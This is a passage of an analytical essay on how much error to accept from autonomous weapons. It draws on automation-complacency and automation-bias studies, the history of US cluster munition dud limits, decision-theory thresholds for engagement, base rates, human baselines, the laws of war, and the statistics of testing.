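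The proposal has a clear practical merit, because the person who must predict the weapon's behaviour is present while it is failing. The British card refers to a weaker version of the same idea in the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, which require suitably qualified staff who understand a system's behaviour and limits.

Wood acknowledges that the analogy with dogs has limits. A dog's mistake is usually confined to that dog, whereas networked weapons can share a fault. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. To prevent this, an army could pair handlers with a program and load it into expendable vehicles shortly before use. This is probably the only way pairing could work for cheap drones that explode on their first flight.

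It is less clear that familiarity produces accurate predictions. Wood concedes that trust based on familiarity may not translate directly into predictability, and that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour well. An army could easily test this by having handlers and briefly trained operators write down, before each trial of a weapon, whether they expected it to fail, and then comparing both sets of forecasts with the results. Without such evidence, it would be hard to tell whether a handler's gut feeling reflected knowledge gained from experience or only confidence.

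### How steady automation made people miss failures

Long experience with a machine that behaves consistently can also make people stop checking it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports the classic evidence, from a flight simulation with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each participant steered a target symbol with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block, and participants had to notice and correct any that the software missed. The researchers had told them that the software was not completely reliable.

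In the constant-reliability condition, the software caught 14 out of 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) for half the participants and 9 out of 16 (56.25 per cent) for the others. In the variable condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Each person completed twelve blocks, and the software caught no malfunctions in the last two.

The two groups differed significantly in all but the first of the twelve blocks. People working with variable automation soon caught most of the malfunctions the software missed, and their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block. The constant group's rate stayed low until the software failed completely, then rose but never reached the other group's level. The groups had performed equally well when monitoring the gauges unaided, and neither neglected the gauges to do better at steering or managing fuel. Surprisingly, it made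 no significant difference whether constant automation caught 14 malfunctions or only 9.

Poor supervision can cancel out the advantage of a better machine. The alternating software caught an average of 11.5 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, leaving 4.5 for the human. A person who catches 80 per cent of those brings the total to about 15.1. With software that always catches 14, the human would have to catch more than half of the remaining two to match that total.

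*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. When people had other tasks to do while monitoring an automated system, they were substantially worse at detecting its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this sense depends on where busy people direct their attention, so it matters most for an operator who supervises several weapons while also talking on the radio.

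The participants were volunteers at a computer, and even the better software missed one malfunction in eight, a rate no armed force would accept from an air-defence system. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance at 99 per cent reliability or more, but they did not test this. Later work supports the general finding, including a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (quoted by Kahn and colleagues), which concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

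The experiments tested software that failed at a steady rate. Participants could learn roughly how many malfunctions it missed but not which ones, so it resembled System B, whose errors follow no visible pattern. The results therefore give no reason to think that operators would grow careless about failures they can foresee, such as System A's failures in snow.

### Accepting a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn studied a more military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers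 described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch answers after AI advice. The predicted chance of switching rose from 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge, experience and familiarity to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence: people know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. However, much of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. The results for people who had done badly in the practice rounds are better evidence of calibration. The accuracy of their reliance on the algorithm rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

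In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, counting trials where the advice was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are about 18 and 8 per cent after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

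The cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates under-trust. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The published total of 516 is close to that, so it seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

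The cadets' lower rate of automation bias appears to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. West Point selects its students, the public took part three years earlier, and the cadets scored 77 per cent when practising aircraft recognition, against the public's 52. Statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for selection or the gap in time.

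Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description barely affected how often the matched public switched. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence. In the experiment, however, advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the rest. Relying on such descriptions would help cadets in the field only if the claims about testing were true and applied to the conditions they were in.

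Both experiments involve a person who can accept or refuse each recommendation, roughly as the crew of a supervised air-defence system can. The crew of a loitering munition, however, make one decision before launch and may get no chance to correct it.

### What service members say they trust

Surveys measure attitudes rather than reliance. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) asked American service members about working with AI in a hypothetical war against an adversary of similar strength. Respondents generally questioned the merits of teaming people with machines. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. Lushenko has since published a conjoint experiment with the U.S. military. In this design, respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher separate the influence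 of each feature.

An officer can judge a system's specifications and oversight from documents before seeing it complete a mission. That may explain why how much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. On a general scale of trust in AI from 0 to 1, the West Point cadets averaged 0.61 and the matched public 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets were more positive about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

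Trust and performance could in principle diverge widely, as they did in a computer model. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) describes simulations of small teams, with no human participants. Average trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team completed only 33.4 per cent of its tasks. Trust was lowest, at 38.2, in a scenario about recovering from lost trust, which had the highest productivity. These results follow from the rules that Kalluri programmed, including rules for repairing trust after failures, so they are not evidence of how soldiers behave. They are still a reason to measure trust and performance separately.

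### Updates that break expectations

Operators who have learned when to trust a system can misjudge it after a software update. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People worked with an AI adviser over many rounds and used feedback to learn when it tended to be wrong. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate version, but the human and the AI together did worse than before when the new version made mistakes in cases that the old one had got right. Bansal and colleagues call an update "compatible" if it introduces no such errors. They proposed a training method that penalises these errors, though this usually makes the system somewhat less accurate.

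The effect could be large for a weapon like System A, which fails only in snow. Suppose an update fixes that fault but makes the weapon err in 10 per cent of missions at dusk, and that 15 per cent of missions take place at dusk whatever the weather. Over 1,000 planned missions, the new version would make 15 errors and the old one 20, so the new version would do better in any overall test. But operators who keep to their old habits would still cancel the 200 snow missions and fly 120 missions at dusk, with about 12 errors, whereas the old version would have made none on the missions they flew.

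| Operators withhold the weapon in snow | Errors if flown in all 1,000 missions | Errors in the 800 missions they fly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version | 20 | 0 |
| Updated version | 15 | 12 |

Telling operators about the new version's errors at dusk would solve the problem if the developers knew about them. Testers can find such errors by running the old and new versions on the same cases and listing those that only the new version gets wrong. Wood's proposal that handlers take part in retraining would also help, although handlers with years of experience of the old version may have the most to unlearn.

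### Warranted trust and lost vigilance

Consistent behaviour gives operators good grounds for trust when they know how the weapon performed, including its failures, in conditions like those they now face. In the simulator experiments, participants did not always learn of failures. The software confirmed correct responses, but if both the automation and the participant missed a malfunction, the gauge reset itself after ten seconds. Someone who overlooked failures would therefore have seen fewer than occurred, and had even less reason to look for them. Operators of long-range drones may face the same problem, because a wrongful engagement can look like a success if the link fails before impact and nobody inspects the site.

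Rare failures can also be hard for operators to catch. If a supervised weapon wrongly chooses a target once in 1,000 engagements, and an operator oversees ten engagements a week, the first mistake will come after nearly two years, on average. By then, the operator has good reason to place high trust in the weapon, but may be far less likely to stop that mistake than in the first week, particularly if the job includes other tasks. An armed force that counts on the operator as a safeguard would need to measure how many errors operators catch after long uneventful periods, perhaps by inserting simulated errors into exercises.

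Supervising a system is much easier when its failures follow a predictable pattern. System A's operators only have to check the weather before launch, while System B's operators would have to watch all 1,000 missions closely to catch about ten errors. In the experiments, busy people did this kind of close supervision badly.

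## How much error to accept, and compared with what

Operators will not catch every mistake an autonomous weapon makes, so whoever approves the weapon has to decide how many of the remaining mistakes are acceptable. To be usable, a limit such as "no more than 1 per cent error" must also specify which kind of error it covers, what testers count the errors against (shots, flying hours or a whole campaign), the conditions in which it applies, and how confident testers must be that the weapon meets it.

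The effect of a limit on errors depends on whether they are counted per engagement, per hour or per campaign. At a rate of one wrongful engagement in every 1,000, a ship's gun that fires at 20 targets a year would make one error in 50 years, on average, while an army launching 5,000 attack drones a month would make five a month. Counting by the hour can also mislead, because a loitering munition that circles over empty desert for most of its flight will have a low hourly error rate however poorly it distinguishes tanks from tractors. A cap on errors per campaign comes closer to what civilians experience, and under such a cap an army that uses a weapon more often needs a more accurate one.

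An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in some conditions. System A, the imaginary weapon that errs only in snow, would meet a limit of 2 per cent averaged over the year, but its error rate would be 10 per cent in an offensive fought entirely in snow.

When people set an error limit, they most easily leave out how confident testers must be that the system meets it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) warns that testers cannot try every input to an autonomous system, or even know what share of its possible outputs they have seen. A measured error rate is therefore an estimate. Without a confidence requirement, a supplier can meet a limit with a handful of successful trials, whereas showing with high confidence that a system meets a strict limit can take thousands.

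### Limits that armed forces already use

Armed forces have long set numerical limits on how often weapons may explode at the wrong time. Criteria issued in 1968 by Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, require the chance of faulty components causing a premature nuclear detonation to be tiny, both in normal storage and in accidents such as fires. MIL-STD-1316, the American safety standard for fuzes, sets different limits for different stages of a munition's life. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, limits the share of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery that may remain active after they have served their purpose.

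| Weapon | Error | Counted per | Conditions | Most that the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Nuclear warhead | Premature nuclear detonation | Warhead lifetime | Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Nuclear warhead | Premature nuclear detonation | Accident | Abnormal, such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Fuze | Arming or firing | Fuze | Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 |
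| Fuze | Arming too early | Fuze | After that, until the munition is a safe distance from the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Scattered mine | Failure to self-destruct | Activated mine | Within 30 days | 1 in 10 |
| Scattered mine | Still working as a mine | Activated mine | After 120 days | 1 in 1,000 |

No one has tested the strictest of these figures directly, because that would take about a billion warheads. Engineers instead estimate such small probabilities from the failure rates of parts. If two safety locks each fail once in 1,000 uses, and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million uses. The mine rule also combines two failure rates, since each mine needs a back-up that makes it inert if it does not destroy itself. If self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of mines, an independent back-up must fail in no more than 1 per cent of those to keep the combined rate within 1 in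 1,000 (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001).

This method doesn't transfer well to wrongful engagements. A trained classifier's mistakes come from the way the whole program responds to a scene, so engineers can't calculate its error rate by multiplying the failure rates of its parts and have to rely much more on trials in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no numerical limit on errors.

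The American military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882, comes closer to the problem. Its 2012 edition rates each hazard in a matrix by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is over the life of the equipment. An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, and the matrix never rates its risk as low. The risk is high if the accident is at least "occasional", serious if it is "remote" and medium if it is "improbable", which in the standard's example scale means less than one in a million.

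For software, the standard uses degree of control instead of likelihood, because engineers cannot reliably estimate from past data how often new software will fail. The highest of its five control categories, "autonomous", covers software that could cause an accident before a person or another safety mechanism could intervene. If the accident could be catastrophic, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. The standard therefore specifies how much work developers must do, but not an acceptable error rate. This approach suits hand-written code much better than learned classifiers.

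### The 1 per cent limit on cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in mid-air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. It can harm civilians in the area immediately, or years later if they disturb submunitions that failed to explode. The United States set a numerical limit on these duds and then relaxed it, for reasons governments could also give for accepting more error from autonomous weapons.

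The 1 per cent limit on unexploded submunitions began in American export law. From December 2007 Congress barred the sale or transfer of cluster munitions that exceeded it. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Guidance on the Sale of Cluster Munitions* (2011) quotes a later version of the law, which counts duds "after arming" and "across the range of intended operational environments". The law specified the error, the unit to be counted and the conditions, but not a level of statistical confidence. In 2011 the Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the only American cluster munition with explosive submunitions that complied.

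In June 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, applied a similar limit to American forces. Any cluster munition they used after 2018 would have to leave less than 1 per cent of its submunitions unexploded, and no one could waive the requirement. Until then, a combatant commander, one of the most senior officers in the field, had to approve the use of any with a higher dud rate. *Q&A on New DOD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), a US State Department cable to its embassies, explained that the ten-year delay would give the services time to develop and buy replacements. Each service would check the dud rate of its munitions, including after use in combat, and correct any failure to meet the limit.

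Checks after combat were important because failure rates in tests and in the field differed widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), some manufacturers claimed that 2 to 5 per cent of submunitions failed, while mine-clearance specialists frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent. Age, mud and trees cause duds that a trial with new munitions on hard, open ground would miss. The policy had a weakness in that it relied on each service to measure its own failures, and a service that found too many would lose the use of its weapons.

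The limit never took full effect. On 30 November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, allowed commanders to approve the older munitions in extreme situations and set no deadline for replacing them. New purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent limit or have "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds. CBS News described these features as a self-destruct mechanism or a power source that runs out within 15 minutes, and noted that the policy did not define the "sufficient quantities" of safer weapons needed to retire the old ones.

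Shanahan argued that cluster munitions were effective against massed formations and targets whose exact position was unknown, that adversaries had become more capable, and that the Defense Department had underinvested in replacements. He and the American commander in the Pacific also cited a possible war with North Korea. In a statement included in Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*, the Pentagon warned of a "critical capability gap" that would risk much greater military and civilian casualties.

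These arguments were about the drawbacks of going without the weapons and did not depend on any fall in the dud rate. They could still be right. If commanders without cluster munitions fired far more ordinary shells at the same targets, civilians might be worse off, as Shanahan suggested. But a fair comparison would have to include people whom duds injure years later. The department was also partly to blame for being unprepared, since it had known about the deadline for nine years.

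After allowing an exception at home, officials also made exceptions to the export limit. In 2023 the Pentagon put the dud rate of the shells it might send to Ukraine at below 2.35 per cent, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. That upper bound is more than twice the 1 per cent allowed by law. President Biden bypassed the export limit at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). American aid law lets a president do this for assistance that is "vital" to national security.

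Shanahan's policy was still the most recent in March 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) described it. The Pentagon is buying a new cluster shell, the XM1208, from an Israeli state-owned company under a contract worth up to $829.1 million. Responsible Statecraft reported that contractors put its dud rate below 1 per cent in testing conditions, but weapons analysts doubt the safety claims. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026) and three other members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary asking for the dud rate and the conditions in which testers had measured it.

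The unit of the limit also matters, because the same percentage allows more duds from shells that carry more submunitions. An XM1208 shell scatters nine submunitions, and the old 203mm shells that Türkiye wants to pass to Ukraine contain 180 each. At a dud rate of 1 per cent, 100 of the new shells would leave nine duds and 100 of the old ones would leave 180. American officials told Congress in August 2026 that they were prepared to authorise Türkiye's proposed transfer, which contains more than 10 million submunitions in total. A dud rate of 1 per cent would leave about 100,000 duds, and 10 per cent, the bottom of the clearance specialists' range, would leave about a million.

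A dud limit also does not protect civilians from submunitions that explode on time. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties worldwide in 2025 from attacks and leftover duds combined. Civilians made up 87 per cent of those whose status was known. The organisation campaigns for a complete ban, which 112 states have accepted by joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate", a criticism that would apply even to a weapon with no duds.

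The one munition that complied in 2011 dealt with duds partly in a way that introduced another possible error. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) explains that sensor-fuzed submunitions sense and destroy vehicles without leaving a large area of unexploded ordnance. Such a weapon can also attack the wrong vehicle, such as a bus, and an army that judged it only by its dud rate would not have measured how often that happened.

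### When to attack and when to hold fire

Decision theory gives a simple rule for balancing wrongful engagements against missed targets. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful engagement, *M* the cost of a missed target, and *p* the probability that the object in view is a valid target. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Attacking is the less costly choice only when

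*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should attack only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, and if the two errors are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

The rule can also be used to work back from a threshold to the ratio of harms it implies. A developer who programs a weapon to attack anything with at least a 70 per cent chance of being a tank has, perhaps without realising it, treated a wrongful engagement as only about 2.3 times as bad as a missed target. A threshold of 95 per cent implies a ratio of 19 to 1. Every threshold implies some ratio, so someone should choose it deliberately and write it down.

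The simple rule leaves out the option of checking with an operator. Suppose *W* is 9, *M* is 1, and checking with an operator who always gives the right answer adds a loss of 0.2, mostly from delay. The weapon should then check whenever *p* is between 20 per cent and about 98 per cent, and act on its own only outside that range. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon has to go back to the 90 per cent threshold, and it will make errors that a brief radio exchange would have prevented.

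It is harder to say who should set *W*. Soldiers suffer most of the consequences of missed targets, because a tank that a drone misses may fire on them, while civilians suffer most of the consequences of wrongful engagements, and those near the front usually have no say in the enemy's procurement rules. A commander under fire has good reason to set *M* high, as does a manufacturer that loses sales when its weapon misses tanks. These are reasons to have the ratio set before a battle, by someone accountable for both kinds of harm. But *M* varies between missions. Missing a lorry on a quiet road does less harm than missing a missile heading for a hospital, so one ratio for every mission would be too crude.

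Some people will object to assigning a numerical value to civilian lives at all. Suppose a warship with a crew of 300 detects an approaching object on radar that is either a missile or an airliner carrying 300 people. If the missile would kill everyone aboard the ship, firing on an airliner and failing to fire on a missile would each lead to 300 deaths, so the rule permits the crew to fire at anything more likely than not to be a missile. Many people would find that far too permissive because they think killing passengers is worse than failing to save sailors. A higher *W* would reflect this view, but the formula can't determine how much higher it should be. The formula also can't represent the view that some killings are wrong whatever they would achieve.

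### How rare targets change the odds

The probability *p* depends on who is in the area as well as on the weapon. Suppose software picks out combatants in a crowd of 1,000 people. It detects 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians.

| In a crowd of 1,000 people | 50 combatants | 10 combatants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combatants flagged | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilians flagged | 19 | 19.8 |
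| Civilians' share of those flagged | 29% | 68% |
| Highest false-alarm rate at which 90% of those flagged are combatants | 0.56% | 0.11% |

If 50 of the 1,000 people present are combatants, about 29 per cent of the people the software flags are civilians. If only ten are combatants, about 68 per cent are civilians, even though the software is just as accurate, because the 2 per cent of civilians it wrongly flags outnumber the combatants. If attacking a civilian is treated as nine times as bad as failing to attack a combatant, the weapon should not attack on this flag alone in either crowd. The flag would be good enough only if about 160 or more of the 1,000 people were combatants.

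The same arithmetic applies to military vehicles in civilian traffic, so a supplier's accuracy figures are hard to use without local information. An army might approve a weapon at the front line, where almost every vehicle is military, and then send it to a town 50 kilometres behind, where hardly any are. The proportion of military targets can also fall because the enemy withdraws or because the weapon has killed most of the fighters in an area. Civilians then make up a larger share of the people it flags.

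A confidence score does not necessarily correct for this. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of tanks and tractors, and its scores of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten on that mixture. If only one vehicle in 20 on the battlefield is a tank, and the pictures are otherwise similar to those used in training, the same score means about a 32 per cent chance of a tank, because it multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19. A weapon that attacked at a score of 0.9 would appear to satisfy the 90 per cent rule but would be wrong about two times out of three.

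Better targeting information helps because it raises the share of valid targets among the things the weapon's sensors can detect. Confining a search to a field where scouts have just seen tanks may reduce wrongful engagements more than halving the false-alarm rate. This fits the ICRC's finding that existing autonomous weapons operated mostly in places such as the open sea or around bases, against objects and for limited periods.

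### Human soldiers as the baseline

An error rate of 3 per cent is easier to accept if soldiers doing the same job make errors 4 per cent of the time. The best-known argument for judging machines against people is in the roboticist Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information where a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no anger or desire for revenge. It also need not share people's tendency under stress to ignore facts that contradict their expectations, which Arkin connects with the *Vincennes* disaster.

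Arkin expects robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cites a 2006 American military survey in Iraq in which around one in ten soldiers and Marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He later supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could follow the laws of war better than soldiers. His argument therefore gives a reason to build and test them, but no evidence that any existing weapon meets that standard.

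Human error in war is common. Friendly fire killed 35 of the nearly 150 Americans who died in action in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because analysts had misread an aid worker's movements as preparation for an attack.

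None of this gives an error rate to compare with a machine's. The Gulf War figure is a share of deaths, and it is high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. To calculate errors per engagement, researchers would also need to know how often soldiers fired, held fire and identified their targets correctly, which armies rarely record. Even the count of errors is doubtful. A 2021 New York Times investigation of the Pentagon's files on civilian casualties found that the military attributed about 4 per cent of cases to mistaken identity. The reporters judged it a major factor in 17 per cent of cases at the sites they visited.

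Researchers can get a better baseline by giving people and machines the same scenes. Kahn and colleagues measured how well West Point cadets recognised aircraft, but did not give software the same test. An army could show recorded drone footage to trained crews and to the software, with the same time limit, and compare their wrongful engagements and missed targets. The crews would do better than in combat because they would be less frightened. The software would also do better than in combat if nobody was trying to deceive it.

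### Is an equal error rate good enough?

Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, experienced the kind of error that Arkin hopes to reduce. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts showed the enemy approaching, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

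Ramos nevertheless opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat. He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by pointing out contradictions in the reports, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. But he argues that a person at a window in a city street may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, and that telling the difference requires judgement about intent that more data will not supply.

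Ramos's case supports using AI to check human decisions better than it supports a permanent limit on what machines can do. Trials can measure whether software can distinguish the two figures at the window, and its present weakness doesn't show that it will always fail. Still, Ramos is right that "better than a human" means little without naming the task. Software may beat people at classifying aircraft against the sky and do much worse in a street where every cue is ambiguous.

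Writing for the Lieber Institute, the military lawyer William Boothby points out that people can usually find out why a human decision-maker went wrong and learn from it, but may be unable to find the cause of an AI system's error in time, or at all. Ramos reported his mistake immediately and took responsibility. On this view, a machine with the same error rate as a soldier is worse, because its next error is harder to prevent. Machine errors may sometimes be easier to correct, since engineers can replay the recorded inputs as often as they like and fix every copy at once. But they can do this only if the recording survives, and a drone usually destroys its own recording.

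A weapon with an equal or lower error rate can also make more errors if it is used more often. If soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and err in 4 per cent, they make 40 wrongful engagements. If drones err in 3 per cent but are so cheap and safe to use that the army carries out 2,000 attacks, they make 60. Despite their lower error rate, the drones are worse for the people living there unless the extra attacks shorten the war.

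### Other baselines

The alternative to an autonomous weapon is often something other than a soldier. A loitering munition may replace an artillery barrage, and a ship without an automatic gun may have no defence against missiles that arrive too quickly for a crew to respond. Shanahan's claim that cluster munitions may do less harm than ordinary shells rests on a comparison of this kind, which is appropriate if commanders would otherwise fire the shells. If they would otherwise call off the attack, the weapon should be compared with no attack, and every civilian death counts against the weapon.

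It is also easy to make a weapon look good by choosing a weak baseline, since almost any guided drone will compare well with an unguided rocket. The most informative comparison for deciding whether to remove a drone's operator is with the same drone under an operator's control. If the drone makes wrongful engagements in 1 per cent of attacks with an operator and 3 per cent without one, artillery's higher error rate is no reason to remove the operator while the radio link works. The comparison with artillery becomes relevant when jamming makes remote control impossible, because artillery may then be the alternative.

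An absolute limit, like the one for nuclear warheads, avoids these disputes. It stays the same however badly soldiers have performed and however crude the older weapon was. But it can rule out a weapon that would have saved lives. Under a limit of 1 per cent, an army would have to reject a drone that errs in 3 per cent of attacks, even if the soldiers who would otherwise carry out those attacks err in 4 per cent.

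Requiring a weapon to pass both tests, by doing better than the most likely alternative and keeping its errors below a fixed ceiling, would address some of the weaknesses of each. The ceiling would matter most where the alternative is very bad. Governments might reasonably set it higher for defending a ship than for hunting vehicles near a town, because the ship's crew has fewer other options. Using both tests doesn't settle whether either limit should change as a weapon proves more reliable.

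### What the public will tolerate

Public opinion partly supports Arkin's comparison. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka report a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans. Earlier surveys had found considerable opposition to "killer robots", and the researchers wanted to know what might change it. They examined concerns about accidents, responsibility for bad outcomes, and whether killing by machine violates human dignity.

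People's support for autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone they thought these weapons were compared with weapons under human control. There was only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition. These findings suggest that much of the opposition could weaken if people came to believe that autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes.

The public might still reject a weapon with a better record than soldiers. The participants judged hypothetical weapons, and an average improvement is easier to approve of in a survey than after a drone has hit a school bus. Americans are also unlikely to be the civilians near the target, so using their views to help set *W* would still leave the people at greatest risk out of the decision. And if support depends on what people believe about error rates, a government has a reason to publish favourable figures even if the tests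 behind them were unrealistic.

### What the law requires

The laws of war do not specify an acceptable rate of wrongful engagements. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

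These rules govern what people do with the information they have, so an honest and careful mistake is not necessarily a violation. A crew who launch a well-tested weapon in suitable conditions may act lawfully even if it hits a civilian car, but they may break the law by launching it where they know it fails, even if it hits a tank. An error rate is therefore legally relevant chiefly as evidence of what the crew could expect.

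The word "feasible" also makes the standard depend on the alternatives. If an operator can easily confirm each target by radio, skipping that step is hard to defend, however low the weapon's error rate. If the enemy is jamming every frequency, confirmation may not be feasible, but commanders can still narrow the search area, choose another weapon or wait.

The law also limits the use of the cost formula. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The United States has not joined the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A commander therefore cannot keep lowering the threshold for attack as the harm from missing a target rises. At some point, the belief that the target is military is too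 weak to justify an attack, even if it meets the formula's threshold.

Neither text gives a percentage for that point, and lawyers have generally been reluctant to do so. The same evidence can justify an attack on an approaching missile and be plainly inadequate for an attack on a man at a window. But a program needs a number to run. The Lieber Institute article suggests that states may have to set thresholds of trustworthiness in national policy for different uses of AI, so that testers know what to measure and the lawyers who review new weapons can apply the result. If states do not, the software developer will have to choose how much doubt should stop the weapon from firing.

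## What a record of good performance can prove

Once someone has set a limit on errors, testers have to show that a weapon meets it. A few hundred trials without an error can show that a weapon errs less than 1 per cent of the time, but no practical number of trials can show that an error is as rare as one in a billion. Even a long record is weak evidence if the trials took place in easy conditions, or if the weapon or the enemy has since changed.

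### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of making an error in every trial, and that no trial affects another. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want *n* to be so large that a weapon over the limit would rarely get through without an error. If "rarely" means at most 5 times in 100, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

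*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small error rates, the required number of tests is about 3/*p*. If testers allow one error, they must also include the probability that a weapon with error rate *p* makes exactly one. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and the required number of tests rises to about 4.7/*p*.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
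|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Testers have to choose between these plans in advance. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 if they see one error, a weapon that errs exactly 1 per cent of the time has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

The test also rejects many good weapons. A weapon that errs once in 200 engagements has half the error rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. To pass reliably, a manufacturer needs either a much better weapon or a much longer test that allows some errors.

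As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95 per cent confidence" means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit. To work out that chance, assessors also need to judge how likely it was, before the trials, that the weapon would meet the limit.

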